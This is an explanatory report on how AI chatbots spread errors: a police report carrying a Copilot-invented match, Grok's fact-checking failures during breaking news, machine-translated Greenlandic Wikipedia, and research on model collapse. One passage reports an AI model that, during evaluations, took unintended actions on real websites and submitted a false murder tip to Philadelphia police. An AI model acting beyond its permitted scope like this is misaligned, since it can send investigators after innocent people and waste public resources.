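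The false account harmed the Maccabi fans' reputation by presenting hundreds of them as a mob that had hunted Muslims and thrown bystanders into a river. One officer told the inspectors that the force had based its main media messages on the silver commander's report, so the exaggerations also reached people who never saw it. The exaggerations could have increased hostility on both sides in a city where tension was already high, though neither investigation measured this.

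The police also lost public confidence because of the false account. Police Professional's *IOPC will not rule out conduct investigations over decision to ban Maccabi* reports that Guildford's successor, Scott Green, apologised and called the loss of trust a "direct impact of our actions". It is hard to tell how much of this loss was due to AI. The Board of Deputies of British Jews demanded Guildford's removal on 6 January, in *Jewish leadership organisations call for West Midlands Police’s Chief Constable, Craig Guildford* (2026), before he admitted that Copilot was involved. The Home Secretary withdrew confidence in him on 14 January, the day Cooke's findings appeared, and he retired two days later. By then the exaggerations, the discarded notes and the wrong answers to Parliament had all become public.

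The admission about Copilot added to the suspicion, and UnHerd (2026) argued that it strengthened allegations that the police had fabricated their case. For the West Ham match, however, the admission suggests carelessness rather than fabrication, because the chatbot invented the match and an officer copied it. That difference may not have mattered much to readers who already distrusted the force.

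### The conduct investigation

In its latest update on 26 August 2026, the police watchdog, the IOPC (Independent Office for Police Conduct), said it had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. It is investigating a senior officer, a staff member and Guildford for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct.

The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog is investigating whether Guildford failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the written report. The senior officer, who led the work on the report, allegedly failed to make sure it was accurate. The investigation therefore covers the people who should have checked the information as well as the person who searched for it. The watchdog stresses that an investigation doesn't mean anyone will face disciplinary proceedings.

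According to the update, the written report of 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". That can be true only of the group's reconsideration, because the original decision came eight days before the report.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 another police force received a false statement, directly from an AI system. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was false and was marked as spam, Fortune reported in October 2026. Anthropic disclosed that month that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

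A false tip about a murder could do more harm than a football match that never happened, because it might send detectives after an innocent person. But the people who run a public tip line receive mistaken and malicious messages all the time, so they have to treat every message as unverified. In Birmingham, the false answer came in an email from the force's own intelligence manager, whose colleagues treated it as something the police knew.

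The fact that one tip was marked as spam doesn't show that the Philadelphia police would catch a more convincing one. They called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". If an officer had believed the tip, detectives could have spent those two months investigating it without knowing that it came from an AI.

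## Chatbots as fact-checkers during breaking news

The intelligence manager in Birmingham consulted Copilot privately, which helps explain why the chief constable took months to learn where the invented match came from. On the social network X, people check posts publicly by replying "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers in the same thread.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests on X between February and September 2025, sent either to Grok or to a similar bot from the AI company Perplexity. Some were jokes or taunts, but most seem sincere, so a wrong answer often reaches someone who was trying to check a claim.

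X also has a slower system called Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes about posts, and X displays a note only once raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

### A fake video of a bombed airport

In the first days of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an X user posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport and said it showed Ben Gurion Airport in Tel Aviv. The video got more than 6.8 million views. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, reconstructs what happened in the thread.

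The uploader insisted that the video was real and challenged others to check it with Grok. When he tagged Grok himself, it called the video "likely fabricated". Users kept asking anyway. They tagged Grok 353 times under the post and got 312 replies.

These replies contradicted one another, sometimes within the same minute. Some confirmed that the airport had been destroyed and others denied it. Some attributed the damage to a missile that the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, had fired at Ben Gurion on 4 May. Others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, in some cases because Grok had wrongly detected the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video. The only text in the video was "Tel Aviv", in Arabic.

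A Community Note had appeared under the post by 2:39 p.m. US Eastern time, when the earliest screenshot showing one was taken. Before then, 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% said the damage was real but named a different airport. Grok began citing the note at 2:40 p.m. and did so 67 times to say that the video was fake, although a few replies still called the footage real.

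At least 67 of the 312 replies came after the note, so at most 245 came before it, and at most about 76 of those wrongly confirmed the attack on Tel Aviv's airport. DFRLab did not trace whether anyone shared these replies.

### Why errors cluster in the first hours

On Sunday 14 December 2025, an attack on a Hanukkah gathering at Bondi Beach in Sydney killed at least 15 people. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of the attackers. *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* (Atkinson, 2025) found that somebody set up a website that same day with an article naming him as Edward Crabtree. For a few hours there was a data void, meaning that little reliable information was available, and Grok repeated the false name. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, dates Grok's first error about the attack to early Monday morning. Users repeatedly corrected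 Grok, and its answers gradually improved, though it still sometimes credited Crabtree.

Grok also misidentified images of Ahmed. It described the genuine video of his struggle as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, according to AAP FactCheck's *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack*. X users then added a note to Grok's reply, calling it misleading. Grok also mistook a picture of Ahmed for one of an Israeli hostage held by Hamas, according to an AFP story carried by TNX Africa.

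A system can often identify an old photograph by finding pages that describe it. No such pages exist yet for a video from the last hour, so the system has to rely on what the video resembles and on news about the event. Even accurate news can mislead it. When users asked Grok about another AI-generated video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, it cited CBS News, Newsweek and CNN in support of the video. These outlets had reported real strikes on Israel, which made a video of a strike plausible but could not show that this one was genuine.

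Chatbots also give different people different answers. The variation comes partly from the random choice of words described earlier, and partly from how people word their requests and from search results, which can change by the minute when news is breaking.

Grok did better with a written rumour. In June 2025, a post with over four million views claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies about the claim, and all of them said that Grok could not verify it, which is the right answer when good evidence is missing.

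Chatbots had been moving away from such answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly tests ten leading chatbots on false claims in circulation. The Decoder reported that between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of answers that repeated the falsehood rose from 18% to 35%, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to web access and to updates that made chatbots decline less often, and adds that both also made them more accurate for some prompts.

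If the questions were equally hard, fewer refusals would explain only part of the increase in wrong answers. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the questions and got 18% of all the questions wrong, so 26% of their answers were wrong. At that rate, answering every question in 2025 would have produced 26% wrong answers, not 35%. Either searching the web made the answers worse, or the questions that chatbots used to decline were harder. If every answer that wasn't wrong was a debunk, debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%.

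### Agreement with human fact-checkers

A few spectacular errors are weak evidence of how good Grok's replies usually are. Renault and colleagues compared its verdicts on 100 posts with those of professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a later version of the study, with 188 posts and three fact-checkers, in which the two rates are nearly equal.

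Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. They narrowed these to 29,294 posts that were still online and not replies to other posts, and used an AI model to classify Grok's answers. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the posts and called 51.4% of those 19,042 true. As a check, they gave 600 of the requests to a Perplexity model with web search.

Their data also allow a comparison with Community Notes. X displayed a critical note on 1.6% of the posts Grok had called true (roughly 155) and 7.0% of those it had called false (roughly 650). Grok had therefore already rejected about four in five of these noted posts. Over a third of the notes on "true" posts concerned missing context or side details and did not dispute the main claim, so Grok and the volunteers directly contradicted each other on about one in eight of the noted posts.

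| Comparison | Sample | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok and professional fact-checkers, earlier version | 100 posts | 54.5% (fact-checkers with one another: 64.0%) |
| Grok and professional fact-checkers, later version | 188 posts | 57.9% (fact-checkers with one another: 59.3%) |
| Grok and Perplexity's bot on X | Posts that both rated | 52.6% (opposite verdicts: 13.6%) |
| Perplexity's model, where Grok said "true" | 177 requests | 84.2% |
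| Perplexity's model, where Grok said "false" | 178 requests | 79.8% |
| Displayed Community Notes and Grok | About 800 posts | About 80% |

The first three figures are lower partly because they include in-between ratings, on which careful people can easily differ. The last three cover only posts that Grok called true or false. Displayed notes are also an easy test because X shows them mostly on falsehoods that many volunteers recognise.

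The 57.9% agreement rate is close to what two professional fact-checkers would have reached with each other on these posts. But the comparison treats all disagreements alike. Two fact-checkers may differ over whether a politician's claim is false or merely misleading, whereas Grok's errors include claims that airports were bombed when they were not. The samples also cover all kinds of posts, not only those about breaking news. Indicator, a publication about online deception, thinks Grok is probably right more often than wrong overall, but strongly advises against relying on a single reply about fast-moving news or images of conflict.

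Readers get little help in judging a reply for themselves. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

### Tests by fact-checkers and broadcasters

In August 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published a test that comes closer to the conditions of breaking news. From February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models shortly before publishing their article, and again afterwards.

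Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months, 33 before publication and six after. Pictures or videos were involved in 27 of the 33. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window as real, and several models placed footage of fires in the wrong country. Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so an error rate cannot be calculated.

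OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used developer access, which differs from the products most people use. Google added that some of the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims when the company retested them. Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Full Fact's articles were already online, so the result doesn't show what users would have seen in the first hours. OpenAI also pointed out, more persuasively, that Full Fact often gave the models a link to a social media post instead of the image itself. If a model can't open the link, its answer about the image is a guess. It should tell the user that it couldn't see the image, but failing to do so is a different error from misjudging an image.

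Publishing a fact-check often helped. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right afterwards. But two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of the Earth supposedly taken during the Artemis II moon mission. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then denied that he was the mayor.

Chatbots do better on settled subjects. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading models the same 22 questions on topics such as voter ID and asylum support every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But models repeatedly gave outdated figures and rules that apply in only one part of the UK.

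The largest audit of AI assistants' answers to news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union carried out with the BBC and other public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. According to the German broadcaster DW, which took part, the journalists scored the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and separation of fact from opinion.

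The EBU (2025) press release reports at least one significant problem in 45% of the chatbots' answers. That figure includes the 31% with sourcing problems, which may still be true, although it is often taken as an error rate. The figure closest to an error rate is the 20% with major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing.

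The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since assistants compete with them for audiences. But the EBU report notes that the BBC's results improved between its first study and this one, with the share of answers that had significant problems falling from 51% to 37%. The figures date from October 2025, and developers have since replaced the models. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the figures in July 2026, and that 10% of people in a large survey now use chatbots for news.

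### Ranking, screenshots and repetition

Platforms can amplify an error even when few people see the chatbot's reply. Every request to Grok about a post is also a reply to that post, and feeds that rank posts by engagement usually count replies in a post's favour. The hundreds of requests under the airport video may therefore have helped it spread, including those that got a correct answer, though DFRLab did not measure this. If they did, the uploader's challenge to check his video with Grok helped promote it.

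Grok's replies appear deep in threads, where few people scroll. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that the median reply had 44 views and no likes or reposts.

A screenshot can separate a reply from the other answers in its thread and from any later correction. It also lets people choose which reply to post elsewhere. If each request under the airport video had an independent 31% chance of producing a confirmation, someone who asked three times would have had a 67% chance of getting at least one.

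In October 2025, a Community Note accused the US news channel MSNBC of passing off old footage as a current protest. Screenshots of the note circulated before volunteers had finished rating it. The footage was current, the Columbia Journalism Review reports. In *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*, the debunking site That's Nonsense blames Grok for the same mistake. It is unclear whether the note's writer had relied on Grok.

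A chatbot can repeat a claim more easily than a person can, because it writes a new reply for everyone who asks. A reader who scrolls past ten confirmations may take them for ten pieces of evidence when they all come from one model. The Sydney Morning Herald's *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025) describes Grok as amplifying falsehoods about the identity of the bystander at Bondi. The name Crabtree had come from a day-old website that few people had reason to visit, but when Grok repeated it, readers got the claim from the chatbot instead.

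### Whether more false content means more false beliefs

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. The internet already contains more falsehoods than anyone could read, and most people consume few of them. In their view, demand limits how much misinformation people consume, so more false content from AI would not necessarily lead people to consume or believe more of it.

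Part of this argument does not apply to a wrong fact-check, because the user asked the chatbot to check a claim and will probably read the reply.

The argument is stronger on audience size. If all 76 possible wrong confirmations of the fake airport video had the median 44 views, they would have had about 3,300 views in total, or one for every 2,000 views of the video. The true number could be much higher, since a few replies reach far more people than the median and this thread was very popular, but most people who saw the video probably never saw Grok's replies about it.

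Renault and colleagues found in a survey experiment that AI fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional ones do in other studies. DeVerna's experiment with headlines suggests that wrong verdicts can change beliefs too. Whether Grok did harm on balance depends on what its readers would have believed without it. If all of them had believed the answer they got before the note appeared, 31% would have thought the video showed Tel Aviv's airport in ruins. Grok would have done harm if fewer than 31% would have thought so without it, and good if more would have. People who ask for a check already have doubts, so harm is quite possible, even though most of Grok's replies did not confirm the video.

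The objection also concerns what the public as a whole believes, but some errors can do harm without a large audience. After the Bondi attack, Grok falsely claimed that a victim had staged his injuries, according to The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*. Such a claim can hurt the man even if only his neighbours read it.

### Answers within a minute

In early 2026, Grok typically answered requests within 59 seconds, which no newsroom can do for thousands of people at once. Only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample ever displayed a Community Note, and those notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Grok's speed advantage is smaller when measured from the time of the post, because people are slow to ask. In Bobek and colleagues' data, they typically requested verification about six hours after the post.

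Grok can also confirm that something is true. X never displays notes that classify a post as "not misleading", and professional fact-checkers seldom publish a verdict of "true". If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, about half of the posts people ask it about are accurate, and people rarely get that confirmation elsewhere.

A missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of a US and Israeli attack, killing 160 children and five members of staff. Genuine videos of the school circulated along with claims that they came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, traced key footage to the school, and the chatbot Grok repeatedly cited its findings to people who asked. By 8 April Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages, with nearly two thirds of the mentions in the first two days of the war, according to ASL19's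 *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). The count doesn't show how many of these replies were correct, and Grok also missed some manipulated material during the war.

Chatbots may also be better than what people would otherwise use. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested them on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

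Chatbots' good answers depend on someone having checked the claim. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* recommends giving models a curated database of evidence, and warns that breaking news could be harder for them than the mostly older claims in its tests. In the airport thread, Grok's answers improved because volunteers wrote a note, which Grok started citing within a minute or so.

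Grok may be reducing the supply of such notes. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected trends from the three months before Grok's launch on X over the following three months. Requests for notes and the numbers of contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the projections. Three months is a short basis for a forecast, and other changes on X could have contributed to the shortfall. Bobek and colleagues found no link between the number of requests to Grok under a post and the post's chances of getting a helpful note, but that doesn't rule out a general decline in volunteering.

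Professional fact-checkers face a similar problem when deciding whether to block the programs that collect pages for AI systems. Blocking them can keep a correction out of a chatbot's answer, but allowing them means people may read the correction without visiting the site that paid for it. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations block these programs and another 22.6% don't know whether they do.

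## Small-language Wikipedias: errors that return as training data

Grok's answers about the fake airport video improved once volunteers wrote a note it could cite. In a language with few speakers, there may be nobody to write a correction, and much of the text online may already be machine output. Greenlandic, with roughly 60,000 speakers, is a well-known example. For years, most articles in its Wikipedia were too short to be useful or made no sense.

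Developers train language models on Wikipedia, among other sources. A model that learns Greenlandic from bad machine translations will probably write bad Greenlandic, which somebody may then add to a website that developers use to train the next model. This cycle could repeat an error many times, but there is much better evidence for some steps than for others.

### How Greenlandic Wikipedia filled with nonsense

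MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that people who didn't speak the language had written most of the Greenlandic Wikipedia with translation software. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd claims that people who couldn't read Greenlandic would miss, such as a statement that Canada had 41 inhabitants.

A meaningless word in an encyclopedia article falsely implies that Greenlandic speakers use it, though the error is less direct than a wrong population figure.

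The software's limits were publicly known before its release. In 2020 Oqaasileriffik, Greenland's language authority, was preparing to release a translation program that had taken five years and 10 million Danish kroner to develop. ArcticToday's *A new Greenlandic translation program is ready to go live in 2021* reports that the authority expected it to translate perhaps half of a text correctly. The authority also warned that the program would help only people who understood both Greenlandic and Danish, since they could spot the mistakes. Most contributors to the Greenlandic Wikipedia did not understand both languages.

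On 12 September 2025 Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition. Its statement, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, attributes the nonsense first to experimental Greenlandic translators and later to tools such as Google Translate, but does not specify how much came from each. One administrator with academic expertise in the language had been finding and deleting the nonsense. The committee moved the content worth keeping to the Incubator, Wikimedia's site for trial editions.

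The Greenlandic Wikipedia never had a community of Greenlandic editors, so AI didn't drive one away. According to the committee, only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. Without translation software, the edition would probably have been almost empty. That would still have been better in one respect, because readers can't learn invented words from an empty page.

People can also do this kind of damage without translation software. In 2020 it emerged that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written thousands of articles for the Scots Wikipedia, largely in English with altered spelling. Translation software lets anyone make the same mistake faster, in any language it supports.

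Other editions besides the Greenlandic one are affected. Volunteers working on four African languages told MIT Technology Review that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine's audit of the edition in Inuktitut, a related language spoken in Canada, found machine-written passages in over two thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences. These are rough estimates, and an uncorrected translation may still be right. The error rate must depend heavily on how well the software handles each language.

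English Wikipedia has enough volunteers to enforce its rules. In March 2026 it prohibited editors from using language models to generate or rewrite articles, though it still allows machine translation from other editions and copyediting of one's own text. An edition with one active administrator could adopt the same rule but would have little chance of enforcing it.

### Why the same bad text matters more in a small language

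Suppose non-speakers publish a million words of bad translation. In a language with ten billion words of good text online, this would be 0.01% of the total. In a language with only four million words of good text, it would be 20%.

Wikipedia is often a large part of the online text available in a small language. German researchers found in 2022 that it was the only easily accessible source of online text for 27 under-resourced languages, according to MIT Technology Review. Developers may also repeat text in small languages during training so that the model sees enough of it, which repeats the errors too.

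Some developers also use Wikipedia to judge the quality of other web pages. CCNet, a tool that Facebook researchers released in 2019, sorts pages in dozens of languages by how closely they resemble Wikipedia articles in the same language. This removes junk when the Wikipedia edition is good, but if an edition consisted mostly of bad translations, such a filter could favour pages with the same faults and reject good ones.

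The structure of Greenlandic adds to the problem. The language builds long words from many small parts, so even a common verb has very many forms, most of them rare. A model may see a correct form once or never in its training data, so if an invented form appears on several Wikipedia pages, the model has little evidence against it.

### What speakers stand to lose

People still grow up speaking Greenlandic, and schools teach in it, so the language is not about to die out. But Danish still dominates the institutions people rely on to get ahead, as minority-rights researcher Mattia Zeba describes in Eurac Research's *Greenland*. Upper secondary schools teach mainly in Danish, many administrative posts go to Danes who don't speak Greenlandic, and public authorities often write legal documents in Danish.

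Reliable translation software could therefore be more useful to a Greenlander than to most users of Google Translate. Someone who reads Danish poorly could use it to understand a court document or a textbook. If bad training text delays such software, its absence will be hard to notice because nobody can point to the program that would otherwise exist.

Speakers of Tunumiisut, in the east, and Inuktun, in the far north, may be worse off still. Their varieties differ a lot from the western standard and receive no institutional support, so there is presumably even less text for models to learn from.

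The clearest harm so far is the time the administrator spent deleting pages that no Greenlander had asked for. The Language Committee also cites a risk of harm to the language, including that nonsense could misrepresent it. That risk seems a reasonable ground for closing a site with hardly any genuine users, but the committee doesn't identify anyone who learned wrong Greenlandic there or a translation program that became worse.

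### How much of the loop is documented

Zeba describes a "doom loop" in which poor translations become training data and make later translations unreliable. His account relies on MIT Technology Review's article, so the two aren't independent evidence.

The first half is well supported. Both Wehr and the Language Committee found machine-made nonsense on the site, and developers commonly train on Wikipedia. The second half is an inference. Nobody has shown that a particular model learned a particular Greenlandic mistake from Wikipedia, or that the model's output went back into an article. A model could also write bad Greenlandic because its training data contained too little of the language.

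Closing the edition may not stop its errors from returning as training data. Wikimedia publishes complete copies of its editions for download, and Common Crawl keeps the web pages it has collected. A developer who uses an old copy will get text that the administrator has since deleted.

An invented Greenlandic word that occurred only on certain Wikipedia pages could serve as a tracer, as "bixonimania" did. Researchers have already run this kind of test in English, using a nonsense phrase from scientific papers.

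### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Scientists use scanning electron microscopy to photograph very small structures, but there is no technique called "vegetative electron microscopy." In November 2022 a Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym noticed the phrase in a published paper and commented on it on PubPeer, a site where scientists discuss papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent research, then found it in several more papers, according to Retraction Watch (2025).

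Magazinov suspected that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a bad scan. In a two-column article from 1959, "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that reads straight across the page joins them.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found two such articles from the 1950s and a second likely source, mistranslation from Farsi. Two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, so a human or machine translator could easily confuse them.

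They then gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, consistently completed them with the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. For one snippet, the 17 most likely continuations from a GPT-3.5 model were all versions of the phrase, 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 reproduced the error years later.

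| Step | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Scanning software joined two columns | Good: the scanned pages show how it happened |
| Iranian authors printed the phrase in 2017 and 2019 | Good for the phrase itself; the translation slip is a likely explanation |
| GPT-3 and later models learned it | Good: they completed the snippets with it |
| They learned it from Common Crawl | Plausible: it fits what is known of the models' training data |
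| Models then put it into new papers | Inferred from its more frequent use in the 2020s |

The evidence for Common Crawl comes from comparing models that differ in more than their training data. GPT-3 is over a hundred times larger than GPT-2, so it could have memorized a rare phrase that was in both models' training data but that GPT-2 failed to memorize.

The test by Snoswell and colleagues is weaker evidence than it seems for the last step, which would complete the loop. A model that completes a sentence from an old paper with the words in the paper's faulty scan has memorised that scan, but it may not use the phrase when a chemist asks it to polish a description of her methods. To show that it would, the researchers would have needed prompts about new experiments.

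Paper mills could also explain the newer papers. They reuse text, so the phrase could have spread from one manuscript to the next without anyone using a model. Retraction Watch treats the phrase as a "fingerprint" of paper mills, and the 2022 paper in which the chemist first saw it matched a Telegram advertisement offering authorship for sale. That paper appeared before ChatGPT's release, although other AI writing and translation tools were already in use.

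Editors didn't always remove the phrase when they learned of it. When it appeared in a 2024 paper on bacterial cellulose, Elsevier first defended it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", then later issued a correction. Springer Nature retracted the 2022 paper, citing several other problems as well.

By April 2025 Google Scholar listed only 22 papers with the phrase, and an expert reader would probably guess that the intended word was "scanning". The case is more useful for tracing how an error spreads than as an example of serious harm. Cleaning up the error is also awkward, because a filter that deleted every page with these three words would delete the pages that explain the mistake.

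### Model collapse and the case for keeping old data

Besides teaching a model nonsense phrases, training on machine text can make it lose real words. Suppose a rare word occurs in one sentence out of a thousand, and a model that has learned this frequency writes a thousand sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word, in which case a new model trained only on those sentences could not learn it or pass it on. After three such rounds, the chance that the word has gone is about 63%. With a hundred thousand sentences per round, the word would almost certainly survive all three, so small languages are also more exposed to this loss.

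Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called the process "model collapse" in a 2024 article in *Nature*. They trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text written by the one before it. Rare content disappeared first. Later models also made errors that the first would almost never have made. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the damage was minor.

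The main experiment used human text only in the first round, but developers have no reason to discard it. In a reply published the same year, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the old data with each model's output and adding the output to the old data. Models of text, images and molecules got steadily worse when the old data was replaced, but not when the output was added to it.

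They also proved the difference for linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. If each round replaces the data, the error after n rounds is n times the original error. If the data accumulate in equal batches, the error is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times the original. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the original with replacement and at most 1.55 times with accumulation. With accumulation, it never exceeds 1.65 times the original, however many rounds follow.

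Later results qualify the reply. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed for a class of simple models that even a 1% share of synthetic data can eventually stop additional data from improving the model. This is compatible with the earlier proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that error stays below a fixed limit, because error can stay below that limit and still stop falling. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight different meanings of "model collapse" in the research by 2025, which explains part of the disagreement.

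Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found that models can learn well from machine-made data if a good enough checker first picks out the correct items. A computer can often check mathematics or program code, but a checker of Greenlandic text has to know the language.

The fear of general model collapse looks exaggerated for English. The web has filled with AI text since 2022, yet the best models have become much more accurate. Developers have vast amounts of older English text, and they filter what they add. The advice to keep the original data is harder to follow when a language had little text to begin with and someone must first separate it from non-speakers' translations.

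### A model of the loop between AI and society

Experiments on model collapse leave out people, who read what a model writes, repeat some of it, correct some of it, and so produce part of the next training set. Bos and Bosi (2026) describe this loop mathematically in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*. They measure distortion, the distance between what people or an AI system believe and the truth, and ask whether it grows or dies out from one round to the next.

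Four quantities determine the answer:

- d, the checking rate: the share of distortion that people correct or forget in each round
- u, the AI share: how much of people's information comes from AI
- a, social amplification: how much conversation, reposting and ranking magnify a distortion in each round
- k, filtering: the share of the AI's distortion that somebody removes before it reaches people

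They combine into two coefficients:

m = (1 − d)(1 − u)a

b = (1 − d)u(1 − k)

The first, m, is how much of people's present distortion survives into the next round by way of other people. The second, b, is how much of the AI's distortion gets through to them. Developers then retrain the AI on a mixture of old data, with share g, and new social content:

people's next distortion = m × people's distortion + b × AI's distortion

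AI's next distortion = g × AI's distortion + (1 − g) × people's distortion

Distortion dies out if m + b is below 1. Suppose people and AI both start with a distortion of 1. After one round, people's distortion is m + b. If this is less than 1, retraining lowers the AI's distortion too, which lowers people's further, and so on. If m + b is above 1, each raises the other's distortion. The value of g affects the speed of this change but not its direction, as long as some new content enters the training data.

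With a checking rate of 0.2, an AI share of 0.3 and no filtering, b is 0.24. If a is 1.3, m is 0.728 and the sum is 0.968, so distortion dies out. If a is 1.4, m is 0.784 and the sum is 1.024, so distortion grows. Filtering more than 10% of the AI's distortion would bring the second sum below 1, because filtering exactly 10% makes it 0.784 + 0.9 × 0.24 = 1.

Distortion can grow very slowly near the threshold. In the second case, it takes about 43 rounds to double if half of each training set is old data, and about 94 if 90% is old. Bos and Bosi don't say how long a round is, but if it lasted as long as it takes to train and release a new model, people would have many years to notice the distortion even in an "unstable" system.

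### More AI, less instability

In Bos and Bosi's equations, a society that relies more on AI needs less filtering whenever it needs any, although they conclude that it needs more.

Without filtering, m + b equals (1 − d) × [(1 − u)a + u]. The part in square brackets is a weighted average of a and 1. Since 1 − d is below 1, the sum can exceed 1 only if that average does, and this requires a to be above 1. But if a is above 1, a larger AI share moves the average down towards 1 and makes the system more stable. Filtering lowers b and doesn't change either result. With a = 1.4 and d = 0.2:

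| AI share (u) | m | b without filtering | m + b | Filtering needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.008 | 0.08 | 1.088 | No amount is enough |
| 20% | 0.896 | 0.16 | 1.056 | More than 35% |
| 30% | 0.784 | 0.24 | 1.024 | More than 10% |
| 40% | 0.672 | 0.32 | 0.992 | None |

Bos and Bosi recognise that the AI share has opposite effects on m and b. They limit their claim about filtering to societies that would be stable without AI, where (1 − d)a is below 1. For these societies, their formula for the required filtering rises with the AI share but gives only negative values. Filtering cannot be negative, so the requirement is zero for all of them.

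It also follows that AI can never make a stable society unstable in this model. If distortion grows with AI, it would have grown without it. But retraining an AI can cause instability that would not occur if the AI were never retrained. With a = 1.4 and an AI share of 30%, an AI with a fixed level of distortion would leave people with about 1.11 times that level. Once developers retrain it on what people write, both people's distortion and the AI's grow without limit.

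These results depend on the assumption that social amplification multiplies what people pass on to one another but not what comes directly from AI. This favours AI because less of the information is amplified when AI supplies more of it. If platforms ranked and promoted AI content just as strongly, a would multiply b too, and the sum without filtering would be (1 − d)a, whatever the AI share.

A later part of Bos and Bosi's paper gives a better argument for their conclusion. In it, people choose how much to check, and they check less as the AI share grows. In the table, raising the AI share from 30% to 40% stabilises the system only if the checking rate stays above about 19.4%. If the rate fell from 20% to 19%, distortion would keep growing. Few people open the links in Google's AI Overviews, so a fall in checking is plausible, though the click data don't show how much people checked before.

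Checking is also more effective in the paper's equations than its policy advice suggests. The advice is that user-level fact-checking and later corrections are insufficient once distortion has entered the retraining loop. In the equations, with a = 1.4 and an AI share of 30%, raising the checking rate from 20% to 22% restores stability without any filtering. With an AI share of 10%, only more checking or less amplification can restore stability, because m alone is already above 1.

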